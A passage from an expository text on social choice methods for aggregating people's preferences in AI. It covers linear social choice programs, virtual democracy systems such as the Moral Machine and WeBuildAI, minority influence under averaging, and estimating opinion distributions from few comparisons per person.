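Nasipuri and colleagues illustrate the difference with one voter and four candidates whose single feature has the values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, LP2 gives a negative weight and a total correction of 3.03, and the linear part reverses four of the six preferences. With λ = 30, LP3 gives a positive weight and a larger total correction of 4.95, but the linear part reverses only two preferences, the minimum possible.

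LP3 penalizes the size of each shortfall rather than the number of reversals, so it does not always minimize reversals. Counting failures exactly requires 0-1 variables, and such integer programs are hard to solve at scale. In the integer version, the number of pairs on which the linear part misses the margin never rises as λ grows, and reaches its minimum once λ is large enough. In simulations with LP3, reversals generally fell as λ rose, but not at every step.

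Theorem 2 of Nasipuri and colleagues bounds the total correction that LP3 uses:

$$\sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \le \min\Bigl\{ \eta \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor + \lambda \eta |\mathcal{P}|,\; (\eta + \Delta\sqrt{d}) \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor \Bigr\}$$

where Δ is the largest distance between the feature vectors of two candidates that 𝓟 compares. The first bound comes from setting θ = 0 and letting the corrections do all the work. Spacing m candidates η apart around zero takes a total of η⌊m²/4⌋, which is 0.4 for the square, so there the features save nothing. The second bound does not depend on λ, so the corrections cannot grow indefinitely as λ rises. The researchers also construct cases that need at least half of η⌊m²/4⌋.

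These bounds concern the size of the corrections, not the accuracy of θ. Without the corrections, θ is not guaranteed to respect unanimity. If the ordering by losses counts only wins and losses, 𝓟 depends only on majority verdicts, and the theorem of Ge and colleagues applies to the linear part. The four electorates above then all give the same 𝓟, so for at least one of them, the linear part of LP2 or LP3 must reverse a unanimous preference or leave all the candidates tied.

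### Testing the programs on the Habermas Machine data

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. In the published data, groups of five people each ranked four such statements about a question. Nasipuri and colleagues used data for 500 questions, giving 2,000 candidate statements, each represented by an embedding with 768 features. They fitted LP2, LP3 and a linear Bradley–Terry model and counted how many preferences in 𝓟 the linear part reversed. They repeated the comparison with fewer features, obtained by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

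| Features | All preferences: LP3 | All preferences: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous preferences: LP3 | Unanimous preferences: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 250 | 20.60% | 23.91% | 8.04% | 6.29% |
| 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

With all 768 features, LP3 reversed 1.39% of the preferences, LP2 1.59% and Bradley–Terry 17.51%. The percentages imply that about a quarter of the roughly 3,000 preferences were unanimous, so LP3 reversed about three unanimous preferences and Bradley–Terry about 17. LP3's corrections were also small, totaling 0.0025. Ranking the statements by corrections alone would take a total of up to 0.02 at the chosen margin of 0.00001.

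However, the researchers counted these violations on the same comparisons they used to fit the weights, and they describe no test on held-out questions. They wanted an accurate linear part so that it could rank new statements, but the results show only how well each method reproduces known preferences.

With 768 independent features, a linear model can fit any orders of four statements for 256 questions. Cover's counting method implies that if the embeddings are in general position, even random orders would usually be feasible together for up to about 400 questions. The experiment had only a quarter more than that, so a low violation rate may reflect the number of features and is weak evidence that θ has captured what people like about the statements. Consistent with this, LP3's violations fell by nearly 12 percentage points between 500 and 768 features, while Bradley–Terry's fell by three.

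With 150 to 500 features, Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous preferences than LP3. A likely reason is that LP3 weights a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the number of votes. A developer who cares most about unanimity could increase the penalty in LP3 for reversing unanimous preferences.

The comparison on majority preferences also favours LP3 by design. Bradley–Terry takes the size of each majority into account, so even a perfect fit may contradict some narrow majorities. The researchers limited the Bradley–Terry optimizer to 100 iterations and the model's weights to between −1 and 1, so it may not have reached its best fit. Holding out whole questions and training Bradley–Terry to convergence would make the test fairer.

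### What richer features cannot fix

More features reduce the conflicts that come from geometry, but no features can remove a majority cycle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate the two sources of error. Let p(a, b) be the average probability that a voter prefers a to b, and let p̃(a, b) be the average of p over all pairs whose features are identical to those of a and b. The reward r can be any function of the features, linear or not. Its expected Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the lowest loss that any set of predictions could achieve by

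$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(r(a) - r(b)))\bigr]$$

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities. The first term, the embedding loss, is the cost of treating different replies as identical. The second, the agreement cost, is the cost of describing the remaining preferences with a single score per reply.

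In the paper's example, three replies have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of voters prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and two-thirds prefer the third to the first. With only the first feature, the first and third replies have the same value, so the model must predict an even split between them. Using both features distinguishes all three replies, but no reward fits the cycle, because the three differences in reward always add up to zero and an exact fit would need them to add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08.

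Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the excess loss. For rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than p̃, and any δ between 0 and ½,

$$\text{excess loss} \;\ge\; 2e + \tfrac{1}{2} \Bigl(\log \tfrac{1 + 2\delta}{1 - 2\delta}\Bigr)^{2} \bar P_\delta$$

where e is the mean squared difference between p and p̃. The quantity P̄_δ is the probability that three random replies form a cycle in which each majority exceeds one half by at least δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided majority. If new features preserve all earlier distinctions, e cannot rise, while a lower bound on P̄_δ cannot fall. For the three replies with both features, the bound is 0.012, and the smallest possible excess loss is 0.038.

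In experiments with simulated voters, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the researchers added dimensions. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so the researchers conclude that the representation with the most dimensions can be suboptimal.

This doesn't follow from the decomposition alone. Any reward that depends on the coarser features can also be written as a function of the richer ones, so adding features can never raise the lowest achievable loss. In the example with three replies, the smallest excess loss is 0.038 with either one feature or two, and the second feature moves all of it from embedding loss to agreement cost. If the total rises with more features, the cause must be limits on the reward or the way the researchers fitted it. A rule such as LP2 makes smaller corrections when the features are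 richer, but it must still drop the same majority preferences wherever there is a cycle.

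## Modelling each person first and then taking a vote

A rule in linear social choice has to express the collective ranking with a single weight vector. Another design keeps a separate weight vector for each person, uses it to predict how that person would rank the candidates at hand, and then applies an ordinary voting rule to the predictions. The collective ranking then doesn't have to be linear. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this approach virtual democracy in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*.

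A vote over predicted rankings can therefore put first the compromise candidate from the earlier triangle example, which no single weight vector can do.

### The Moral Machine system

The framework comes from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018). The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups the car should spare. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The dataset holds 18,254,285 answers from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each.

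Each outcome has 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, the number of each of 20 types of character (such as a pregnant woman, a female doctor or a dog), and the total number of characters. The total is the sum of the 20 counts, so a linear model could express the same preferences without it.

The system works in four steps:

1. **Collect.** Each voter compares pairs of outcomes.
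2. **Learn.** For each voter i, maximum likelihood gives a weight vector θᵢ under the Thurstone–Mosteller model.
3. **Summarize.** The average of all the θᵢ becomes the weight vector of one model for the whole society.
4. **Aggregate.** When a dilemma arises, a voting rule picks a winner from the rankings that the averaged model predicts.

Noothigattu and colleagues meant the last step only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not settle the matter. They added the third step, which summarizes the individual models, because a car has a split second to decide, which they considered too short to consult a million models. Ideally, the summary would predict the same mix of rankings as all the individual models together, but they found no straightforward way to compute one. They instead matched utilities by using the average weight vector, which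 gives every candidate the mean of the voters' utilities.

Fourteen answers per person cannot determine 23 weights. If a person's 14 feature differences are linearly independent, the likelihood has no maximum, so the length of the estimated weight vector depends on when the software stops. Longer vectors then count for more in the average. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few. They point to later work by Kim and colleagues, who assumed that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone's answers help estimate each person's weights. Kim and colleagues' method improved predictions on the same data.

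### Why the voting rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues treat the averaged model's predictions as votes, so a ranking with probability 10% counts as the ballot of 10% of the voters. Voting rules agree on these ballots because of a property called swap-dominance, though they often disagree on others, as Borda and Copeland did for the five voters.

Candidate a swap-dominates b if every ranking with a above b has at least as many ballots as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Suppose a Plackett–Luce model gives A, B and C utilities of ln 3, ln 2 and 0:

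| Ranking with A above B | Share of ballots | A and B exchanged | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33% | B, A, C | 25% |
| A, C, B | 17% | B, C, A | 8% |
| C, A, B | 10% | C, B, A | 7% |

A has the larger share in every row, so A swap-dominates B. Under both the Plackett–Luce and Thurstone–Mosteller models, one alternative swap-dominates another exactly when its utility before noise is at least as high as the other's.

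The theorem covers every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all candidates alike, and never penalizes a candidate for moving up on a ballot. Any such rule makes the candidate with the highest utility a winner, possibly tied with others. Borda, Copeland and plurality all qualify. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that B wins and A doesn't.
2. In each row, take the surplus of ballots that favour A and move B up to just below A. Rising can't hurt B, so B still wins and A still loses.
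3. On the same ballots, move A down to where B started. Falling can't help A, so A still loses.
4. The electorate is now the original one with A and B exchanged. A rule that treats candidates alike must exchange their results too, so A should win, which contradicts step 3.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, obtain similar agreement from weaker conditions. One is position dominance, which requires only that, for every k, at least as many voters rank a in their top k as rank b in theirs.

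The five voters' actual ballots don't have this structure. Three rank A, B, C and nobody ranks B, A, C, which favours A. But two rank B, C, A and nobody ranks A, C, B, which favours B. Neither candidate swap-dominates the other, so voting rules can disagree. In the Moral Machine system, averaging removes this kind of conflict before the vote. The averaged model contains only random noise around one set of utilities, so the result depends heavily on the choice to average and very little on the voting rule.

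### How accurate the system was

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the learning and averaging steps on simulated voters. In the learning test, they checked how often the learned weights led to the same Borda winner as the true weights. In the averaging test, they used the true weights and checked how often the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda vote among the individual models.

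| Simulation | Learning, 30 comparisons per voter | Learning, 100 comparisons per voter | Averaging, many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 5 candidates, 20 voters | 84.3% | 92.4% | 93.9% |
| Same, with 40 voters in the learning test | 89.3% | 94.9% | – |
| Same, with 3 candidates | 88.8% | 93.5% | 96.2% |
| Same, with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% | 94.7% |

More voters help because their errors partly cancel, but the learning step gets worse as the number of features grows. The Moral Machine has more features than any of these simulations and less than half as many answers per person.

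The simulations tested averaging under conditions that favour it. The simulated weights were scattered symmetrically around a single centre, and in a large population of that kind, the majority preference on every pair of alternatives matches the one given by the average weights. The simulations included no groups with opposed preferences.

On the real data, the averaged model picked the Borda winner in 98.2% of cases with two candidates and 95.1% with ten, over 3,000 test cases for each number of candidates. These figures also concern only the averaging step, because the votes were predicted by the individual models. Nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen in the test cases. With two candidates, the Borda winner is the majority's choice, so the averaged model almost always picked the candidate the predicted majority preferred. That could happen because people broadly agree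 or because averaging gives minorities little influence, and the test doesn't distinguish these explanations.

Noothigattu and colleagues also question whether a car should consider features such as gender or profession at all, and they note that the dilemmas leave out the probability and severity of injury.

### Allocating food donations

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to a smaller and better-informed group of voters. The Pittsburgh nonprofit 412 Food Rescue matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organizations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations.

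The electorate had 23 members: three staff, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. All had volunteered for the study, and all but one person was white. The people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues relied on staff of the recipient organizations to represent them.

Candidates were recipient organizations, described by travel time, number of clients, the income, poverty and food access of the neighbourhood, the time since the last donation and the number of recent donations. The type of food also mattered to some participants. The researchers built and compared individual models over three sessions:

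- In the first, each participant answered 40 to 50 random comparisons while thinking aloud. The researchers fitted a linear Thurstone–Mosteller model to the answers. They also tried neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees, but the linear model was the most accurate.
- In the second, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each feature. Thirteen people later answered 50 to 100 more comparisons to retrain their learned models.
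- In the third, 15 participants saw graphs of both models, without being told which was which, and the cases where the models disagreed. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

*WeBuildAI* lists accuracies on 50 new comparisons for 14 of these participants. The learned models average 83% and the written rules 78%, but individual results vary widely. One volunteer's learned model was right only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, while her written rule was right 80% of the time. Another participant preferred his written rule, even though it was 76% accurate and his learned model was 90% accurate, because he thought policy should come from principles rather than a series of cases.

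How people were asked also affected their answers. One staff member found that the comparisons made her think about daily logistics, such as travel time, while writing a rule made her think about poverty and income. She chose the learned model because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. Her two sets of weights differed because she had considered the question in two ways, not because of the random error that the Thurstone–Mosteller model assumes.

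For each donation, the system predicts every participant's ranking of the available recipients and combines the rankings by a weighted Borda count. All but one participant thought influence should depend on a person's role. Averaging their proposals gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Each group's members share its votes equally, so one member of staff has about eight times as many votes as one donor. A dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with the average rank each group gave each one, and makes the final decision.

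Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from March to August 2018 and compared the algorithm's first choices with the dispatchers' decisions:

| Measure | Algorithm | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per recipient (0 is perfectly equal, 100 is most unequal) | 42 | 68 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that received least | about 20% | about 5% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 21.6% | 18.3% |
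| Median distance | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles |

Equality alone is weak evidence for the voting procedure, because choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. It is more impressive that donations went to poorer areas without travelling further. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or didn't take the type of food on offer, but dispatchers also need a recipient who accepts and a volunteer who will drive, so the gains in real use could be smaller.

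Participants said in interviews that the process seemed fair, and some trusted the organization more afterwards. One volunteer trusted it less, because she saw from the comparison of models that staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most.

### Weights for kidney patients

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's comparisons to break ties in a kidney exchange, which matches patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them to other patients' donors. Several sets of matches may help the same number of patients, and the researchers wanted a principled way to choose among them. They asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient and estimated one weight for each type, without modelling each worker or holding a vote. Among the sets that match the most patients,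 the algorithm picks the one with the highest total weight.

Noothigattu and colleagues object to adding up these weights. The weights describe choice probabilities, so if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times as large. That doesn't mean society gains nine times as much from the young patient's transplant. The choice of scale can change who gets a kidney. Suppose one set of matches helps patients with weights 9 and 1, and another helps two patients with weight 4. The first set has the higher total, 10 against 8. But in a Bradley–Terry model, utilities are the logarithms of these weights, and on that scale the second set has the higher total, 2.8 against 2.2. Neither scale clearly measures benefit, since we can't tell from vote shares how strong a preference is.

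The damage is limited because the weights only break ties and never reduce the number of transplants.

### Voting on predictions that contain errors

A virtual election uses predicted rankings, so its result can differ from that of a real election among the same people. Kahng and colleagues ask which voting rules are least sensitive to prediction errors.

They assume that voter i has a true ranking σᵢ* and that the learned model instead produces a random ranking σ with probability

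$$P(\sigma) \propto \varphi^{\,d(\sigma,\,\sigma_i^*)}$$

where d is the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently and φ lies between 0 and 1. This is the Mallows model, which researchers usually apply to voters who all try to perceive the same correct ranking. Here each voter has their own. A φ near 0 means almost perfect predictions, and φ = 1 makes all rankings equally likely. Two neighbours in the true ranking keep their order with probability 1/(1 + φ), and candidates that are further apart are less likely to change places.

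The value of φ depends on which pairs of candidates are used to measure accuracy. Kahng and colleagues put the accuracy of the food-donation models at about 90%. If that is the accuracy for neighbours in the true ranking, φ is 0.11. If it is the accuracy for the first and tenth candidates, φ is about 0.71, and neighbours keep their true order only 58% of the time.

The first theorem concerns the Borda count. If two candidates' true Borda counts, averaged over voters, differ by at least some multiple of κ log κ, where the measured accuracy refers to the first and κ-th candidates, then the predicted rankings of n voters reverse the two candidates' order with probability at most εⁿ. The constant ε can be as small as we like, but a smaller ε requires a larger gap between the counts.

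The second theorem shows that every rule that follows a consistent majority ranking, including Copeland and Kemeny, can fail even when all majorities are large. For example, take ten candidates and two groups:

- 60% of voters rank X first and Y second.
- 40% rank Y first and X last.

The groups agree on the order of the other eight, so the true majority ranking puts X first. With φ = ⅓, a prediction reverses neighbours 25% of the time, so a quarter of the first group's predictions put Y above X. Almost none of the second group's predictions put X above Y, because the two are nine places apart. The predicted support for X over Y is therefore about 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%. Copeland then puts Y first, and this error becomes more likely as the number of voters grows.

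The Borda count doesn't make this error, but it doesn't elect X either. On the true rankings, Y averages 8.4 points and X 5.4, so Borda puts Y first with or without noise. Borda is robust in the sense that errors rarely change its own result, which doesn't help someone who believes that X deserves to win. Kahng and colleagues say that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because the rules measure the gap between candidates differently.

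In simulations with 100 voters and 40 candidates, Borda's errors became rare as the gap between candidates grew. The simulations tested only Borda, so they don't show how often Copeland would fail on typical ballots.

The noise model also assumes that voters' errors are independent, but linear models of different people may well share errors. For example, if the features leave out whether a food pantry has a refrigerator, every model will overrate the pantries without one when the donation is milk. Adding more voters doesn't cancel a shared error like this under any voting rule.

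### What averaging gives a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine the averaging step of the Moral Machine system. They consider two groups, each with identical members. A minority with share α of the population has weight vector θ_D, and the majority has θ_A. Both vectors have length 1, and the collective weight vector θ_C points in the direction of

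$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_D$$

If feature differences point in all directions equally often, two weight vectors disagree on a share of pairs proportional to the angle between them. Of the pairs on which the groups disagree, the minority therefore gets its way on a fraction

$$\frac{\angle(\theta_C, \theta_A)}{\angle(\theta_D, \theta_A)}$$

The formula gives these results:

| Minority's share of the population | Groups 60° apart | 90° apart | 120° apart | 150° apart |
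|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 4.8% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.3% | 25.8% | 21.1% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 39.0% | 37.4% | 34.1% | 25.5% |

The minority always wins a smaller share of disputed pairs than its share of the voters, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement, because opposed vectors partly cancel and what remains points mostly in the majority's direction. In the five-voter example, the groups are about 108 degrees apart. If every vector were scaled to length 1, the two dissenters would win 36% of disputed pairs, close to their 40% share of the voters. A minority of 30% with views nearly opposite to the majority's would do much worse.

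Feffer and colleagues chose identical members to simplify the analysis and argue that more varied groups would not remove the problem. The assumption of equal lengths also matters, because the Moral Machine system averages the fitted vectors without rescaling them, so a group's influence there also depends on how consistently its members answer.

### When people misreport their weights

The results change if each group can report any weight vector of length 1 and wants θ_C to be as close as possible to its true preferences. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always choose a report that makes θ_C equal to its own true vector, whatever the minority reports. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any stable outcome, where neither group can gain by changing its report.

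Suppose 60% of voters care only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and 40% care only about the second, with weights (0, 1). If everyone is honest, the average is (0.6, 0.4) and the minority wins 37% of disputes. But the majority can claim to dislike the second feature and report (0.745, −0.667). The average is then

$$0.6 \times (0.745, -0.667) + 0.4 \times (0, 1) = (0.447,\ 0)$$

which has exactly the majority's direction. The minority can't improve on its honest report, so this outcome is stable.

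A stable outcome in which each group makes one definite report exists only if

$$\angle(\theta_A, \theta_D) < 180^\circ - \arcsin\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The limit is about 138 degrees for a minority of 40% and about 155 degrees for a minority of 30%. Groups more opposed than this would keep revising their reports in response to each other.

Feffer and colleagues argue informally that group members don't need to coordinate, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the collective vector. This argument is more plausible for 23 stakeholders who have seen one another's models than for a million visitors to a website, each of whom has a negligible effect on the average. Visitors also answer comparison questions instead of stating weights, so they would have to work out which false answers produce the vector they want.

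Two alternatives discourage lying in this setting, but each has a drawback. Taking the median of each weight separately gives neither group a reason to misreport, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship picks one person at random and follows that person's weights. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority's preferences prevail with probability α, in proportion to its size. The usual objection is that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. Drawing a new person for each decision would even out the effects of chance over many decisions, which suits food donations better than a single major decision.

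### Voting at the time of the decision

Replacing the average with a vote over the individual models for each decision, as the food-donation system does, doesn't help the minority when there are only two candidates. Borda, Copeland and plurality all follow the majority in that case, so a united minority of 40% loses every dispute. Averaging would let it win some if everyone reported their preferences honestly, so voting on pairs is worse by the measure that Feffer and colleagues use.

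Voting has an advantage when there are more candidates, because a Borda vote can then select a compromise. People also don't gain extra influence in a vote by having a long weight vector, so any difference in influence is deliberate, as when participants gave 46% of the votes to the staff of 412 Food Rescue.

A designer who wants minorities to have proportional influence can choose a rule for that purpose, such as the Proportional Sequential Borda rule that Baharav and colleagues tested.

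Voting doesn't remove the incentive to misreport, and Feffer and colleagues note that the Borda count is also open to strategic voting. But a voter in a virtual election has less freedom than one with a paper ballot. To lower a strong rival's ranking, the voter has to distort the weights on the rival's features, and those weights then apply to every later decision.

Speed is a fairly weak reason for averaging the models, because scoring one candidate with 1.3 million models of 23 weights takes about 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in well under a tenth of a second. A random sample of a few thousand models would be faster still and would nearly always give the same winner unless the vote was close. The whole process took about five seconds per food donation.

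Modelling each person may be harder to carry over to chatbots than taking the vote. Eldagla and colleagues gained almost nothing from fitting individual weights to chatbot users. If the individual models barely differ, voting over them gives nearly the same result as using the shared weights.

Some critics object to the list of candidates rather than to how the votes are counted. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) criticizes several systems, including the Moral Machine system and the food-donation system. It uses the example of an algorithm that assigns students to schools to argue that aggregating individual preferences is not enough for democratic control. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) starts from the related problem that many policy questions are too nuanced for a choice among a few fixed options.

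In the spring 2026 Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026) still teaches virtual democracy with the 2019 food-donation results, then presents generative social choice as a way to handle alternatives that nobody has listed in advance. The new method relies on two kinds of query. The first uses a participant's survey answers to predict how satisfied they would be with a given statement. In virtual democracy, the weight vector serves this purpose. The second writes a new statement for a chosen group of participants. Given a number r, it looks for the statement that maximizes the satisfaction of the group's r-th most satisfied member, so that at least r people like it.

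## Learning the spread of opinion from one or two answers per person

Fitting a weight vector to each person takes dozens of answers, and many annotators give only a few. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, cite a dataset from LM Arena, a website where users compare replies from two language models. It has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. That is too few to learn what any one user wants, but it may be enough to learn how weights vary across the population. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* works out what a researcher can learn about a population from one or two answers per person.

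### The electorate as a distribution

The paper scales every voter's weight vector θ to length 1. A voter is then a point on a sphere (a circle if there are two features), and the electorate is a distribution over those points. Two summaries of the distribution matter most:

- The *first moment*, M₁ = E[θ], is the average weight vector.
- The *second moment*, M₂ = E[θθᵀ], is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the average of θᵢθⱼ. Its diagonal measures how strongly people feel about each feature, whether they like or dislike it. The other entries measure whether people who like one feature tend to like another.

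For a candidate with feature vector x, the average utility is ⟨M₁, x⟩ and the variance of utility across voters is

$$x^\top M_2\, x - \langle M_1, x \rangle^2$$

After scaling, each of the five voters from the running example has weights of about (0.89, 0.45) or (−0.71, 0.71). Their first moment is (0.25, 0.55), and the diagonal of their second moment is 0.68 for technical detail and 0.32 for plain summary. Detail has the smaller average weight because the voters disagree about it, and only the second moment distinguishes this disagreement from indifference.

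### One answer identifies the average

Suppose each voter answers one question, given by a vector q that is the difference between two candidates' features. A researcher draws the direction of q uniformly at random. The voter's answer r is 1 if ⟨θ, q⟩ ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise.

For a given voter, the questions that get a 1 fill the half of the sphere centred on θ. When we average them, the sideways parts cancel by symmetry and only the part along θ remains:

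$$\mathbb{E}[r\,q] = c_d\,\theta, \qquad c_d = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\bigl(\tfrac{d+1}{2}\bigr)}$$

The constant c_d is 1/π for two features and about 1/√(2πd) for many. Averaging over voters as well gives c_d M₁, so a simple estimate from T voters is

$$\hat M_1 = \frac{1}{c_d\,T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} r_i\, q_i$$

The candidate with the highest ⟨M̂₁, x⟩ then has nearly the highest average utility. To bring the error in M̂₁ below ε with probability 1 − δ, the method needs on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/δ) voters. By direct calculation, a root-mean-square error of 0.05 requires about 12,000 voters for ten features and nearly a million for 768. Counting a "no" as −1 instead of 0, and halving the resulting estimate, roughly halves the number of voters needed.

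This agrees with Hollender and Kraiczy's proof that a pooled Bradley–Terry fit to balanced data also points in the direction of the average scaled weight vector.

### What one answer hides

Suppose half the voters in one electorate have weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), so they are split over technical detail and indifferent to summaries. In a second electorate, half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1), so they are split over summaries and indifferent to detail.

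On any question, two voters with opposite weights give opposite answers unless both are tied. Both electorates therefore split 50–50 on every untied question, and both have a first moment of (0, 0). Collecting one answer per voter to such questions can't distinguish the electorates, no matter how many voters are asked. But a very detailed response would please half of one electorate and annoy the other half, while everyone in the second electorate would be indifferent.

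Economists met the same problem earlier, in models of consumers who each make one yes-or-no choice. Gautier and Kitamura (2009), in *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models*, split the density f of weight vectors into an odd part and an even part:

$$f^-(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(\theta) - f(-\theta)\bigr), \qquad f^+(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(\theta) + f(-\theta)\bigr)$$

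With one answer per person, we can identify only the odd part of the distribution of opinion, which is how many more people hold a view than hold its exact opposite. We can't tell how many hold either view.

However, if nobody's weight vector is the opposite of anybody else's, the difference gives the number itself. Gautier and Kitamura therefore recover the whole distribution when all weight vectors lie in one half of the sphere, for example because everyone dislikes higher prices. This condition means that there is some question everyone would answer the same way. The five voters meet it because they all like plain summaries. Even then, small errors in the measured shares can cause large errors in the reconstructed distribution, so Gautier and Kitamura smooth their estimate.

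### Two answers from the same person

A second question to the same voter separates the two electorates. Suppose the researcher asks everyone to choose between these replies:

1. One with full detail and a full summary, at (1, 1), or one with half a summary, at (0, ½).
2. One with full detail only, at (1, 0), or one with half a summary, at (0, ½).

| Choices | Electorate split over detail | Electorate split over summaries |
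|---|---|---|
| Detailed reply both times | 50% | 0% |
| Detailed reply in question 1 only | 0% | 50% |
| Detailed reply in question 2 only | 0% | 50% |
| Half a summary both times | 50% | 0% |

Each question still splits both electorates evenly. The difference lies in which answers come from the same person.

In general, if the researcher draws two directions q and q′ independently, the expected value of r r′ q q′ᵀ for one voter is c_d² θθᵀ. Averaging over T voters and dividing by c_d² gives the estimate

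$$\hat M_2 = \frac{1}{c_d^2\,T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} r_i\, r'_i\; q_i\, q_i'^{\top}$$

The number of voters needed is of order (d/ε²) log(d/δ), so it grows with the number of features about as slowly as it does when estimating the average. The same method estimates the k-th moment, which averages products of k weights, from k answers per voter.

Two answers per voter identify the entire distribution. Single answers are enough to identify every moment of odd order, and the second answer makes it possible to identify those of even order. For example, the product of four weights θ₁θ₂θ₃θ₄ is θ₁ times θ₂θ₃θ₄, and both factors have odd order. One of a voter's answers gives an estimate of θ₁, the other gives an estimate of θ₂θ₃θ₄, and multiplying them gives an estimate of the product. Every moment of even order can be split this way, and the odd and even moments together determine the distribution.

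However, the proven bounds on the number of voters needed are large. For the k-th moment, the bound is of order k(d + 1)^(3k+2)/ε² with two answers per voter, and (2π)^k k d^⌈k/2⌉/ε² with k answers, ignoring logarithms. For the fourth moment with ten features, the factors in front of 1/ε² are about 10¹⁵ and 620,000. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer voters, but for now the theorem shows only what is possible in principle.

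### Asking about strong preferences

A single question can also be enough if it asks whether the voter *strongly* prefers one reply, meaning that ⟨θ, q⟩ is at least a threshold τ between 0 and 1. Voters with opposite weights can then both say no. With q = (1, 0) and τ = ½, half the voters say yes in the electorate split over detail, and none do in the electorate split over summaries.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that one such answer per voter identifies the first two moments for every threshold, and the whole distribution for almost every threshold. The exceptions are thresholds at which some higher moment drops out of the equations. With three features, for instance, the third moment drops out at τ = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. Close to such a threshold, the estimate greatly magnifies noise, and the paper gives no bound on the number of voters needed.

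The theorem also assumes that everyone means the same thing by "strongly". The threshold has to suit the number of features. In 768 dimensions, the inner product of a voter's weights with a random question of length 1 exceeds 0.1 only about 0.3% of the time, so with a threshold of ½, almost no answers would be positive.

### Choosing with inequality in mind

With two moments, a designer can penalize inequality. *Risk-adjusted welfare* is the average utility minus α times the standard deviation of utility across voters, where α sets the size of the penalty. The table applies it to the five voters and the four answers from earlier, including D, which has both detail and a summary.

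| Answer | Utility for the three voters | Utility for the two voters | Average | Standard deviation | Score with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | −0.71 | 0.25 | 0.78 | −0.53 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.34 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

D has the highest average, but B has the highest score once α exceeds about 0.48.

This objective can override a unanimous preference. Suppose an answer is worth 0.01 to each of the three voters and 1 to each of the other two. Its average utility is 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. With α = 1 it scores −0.08, less than the empty answer C, although all five voters prefer it to C. The objective is also harder to estimate than average utility. Under the proven guarantee, halving the error takes about 16 times as many voters.

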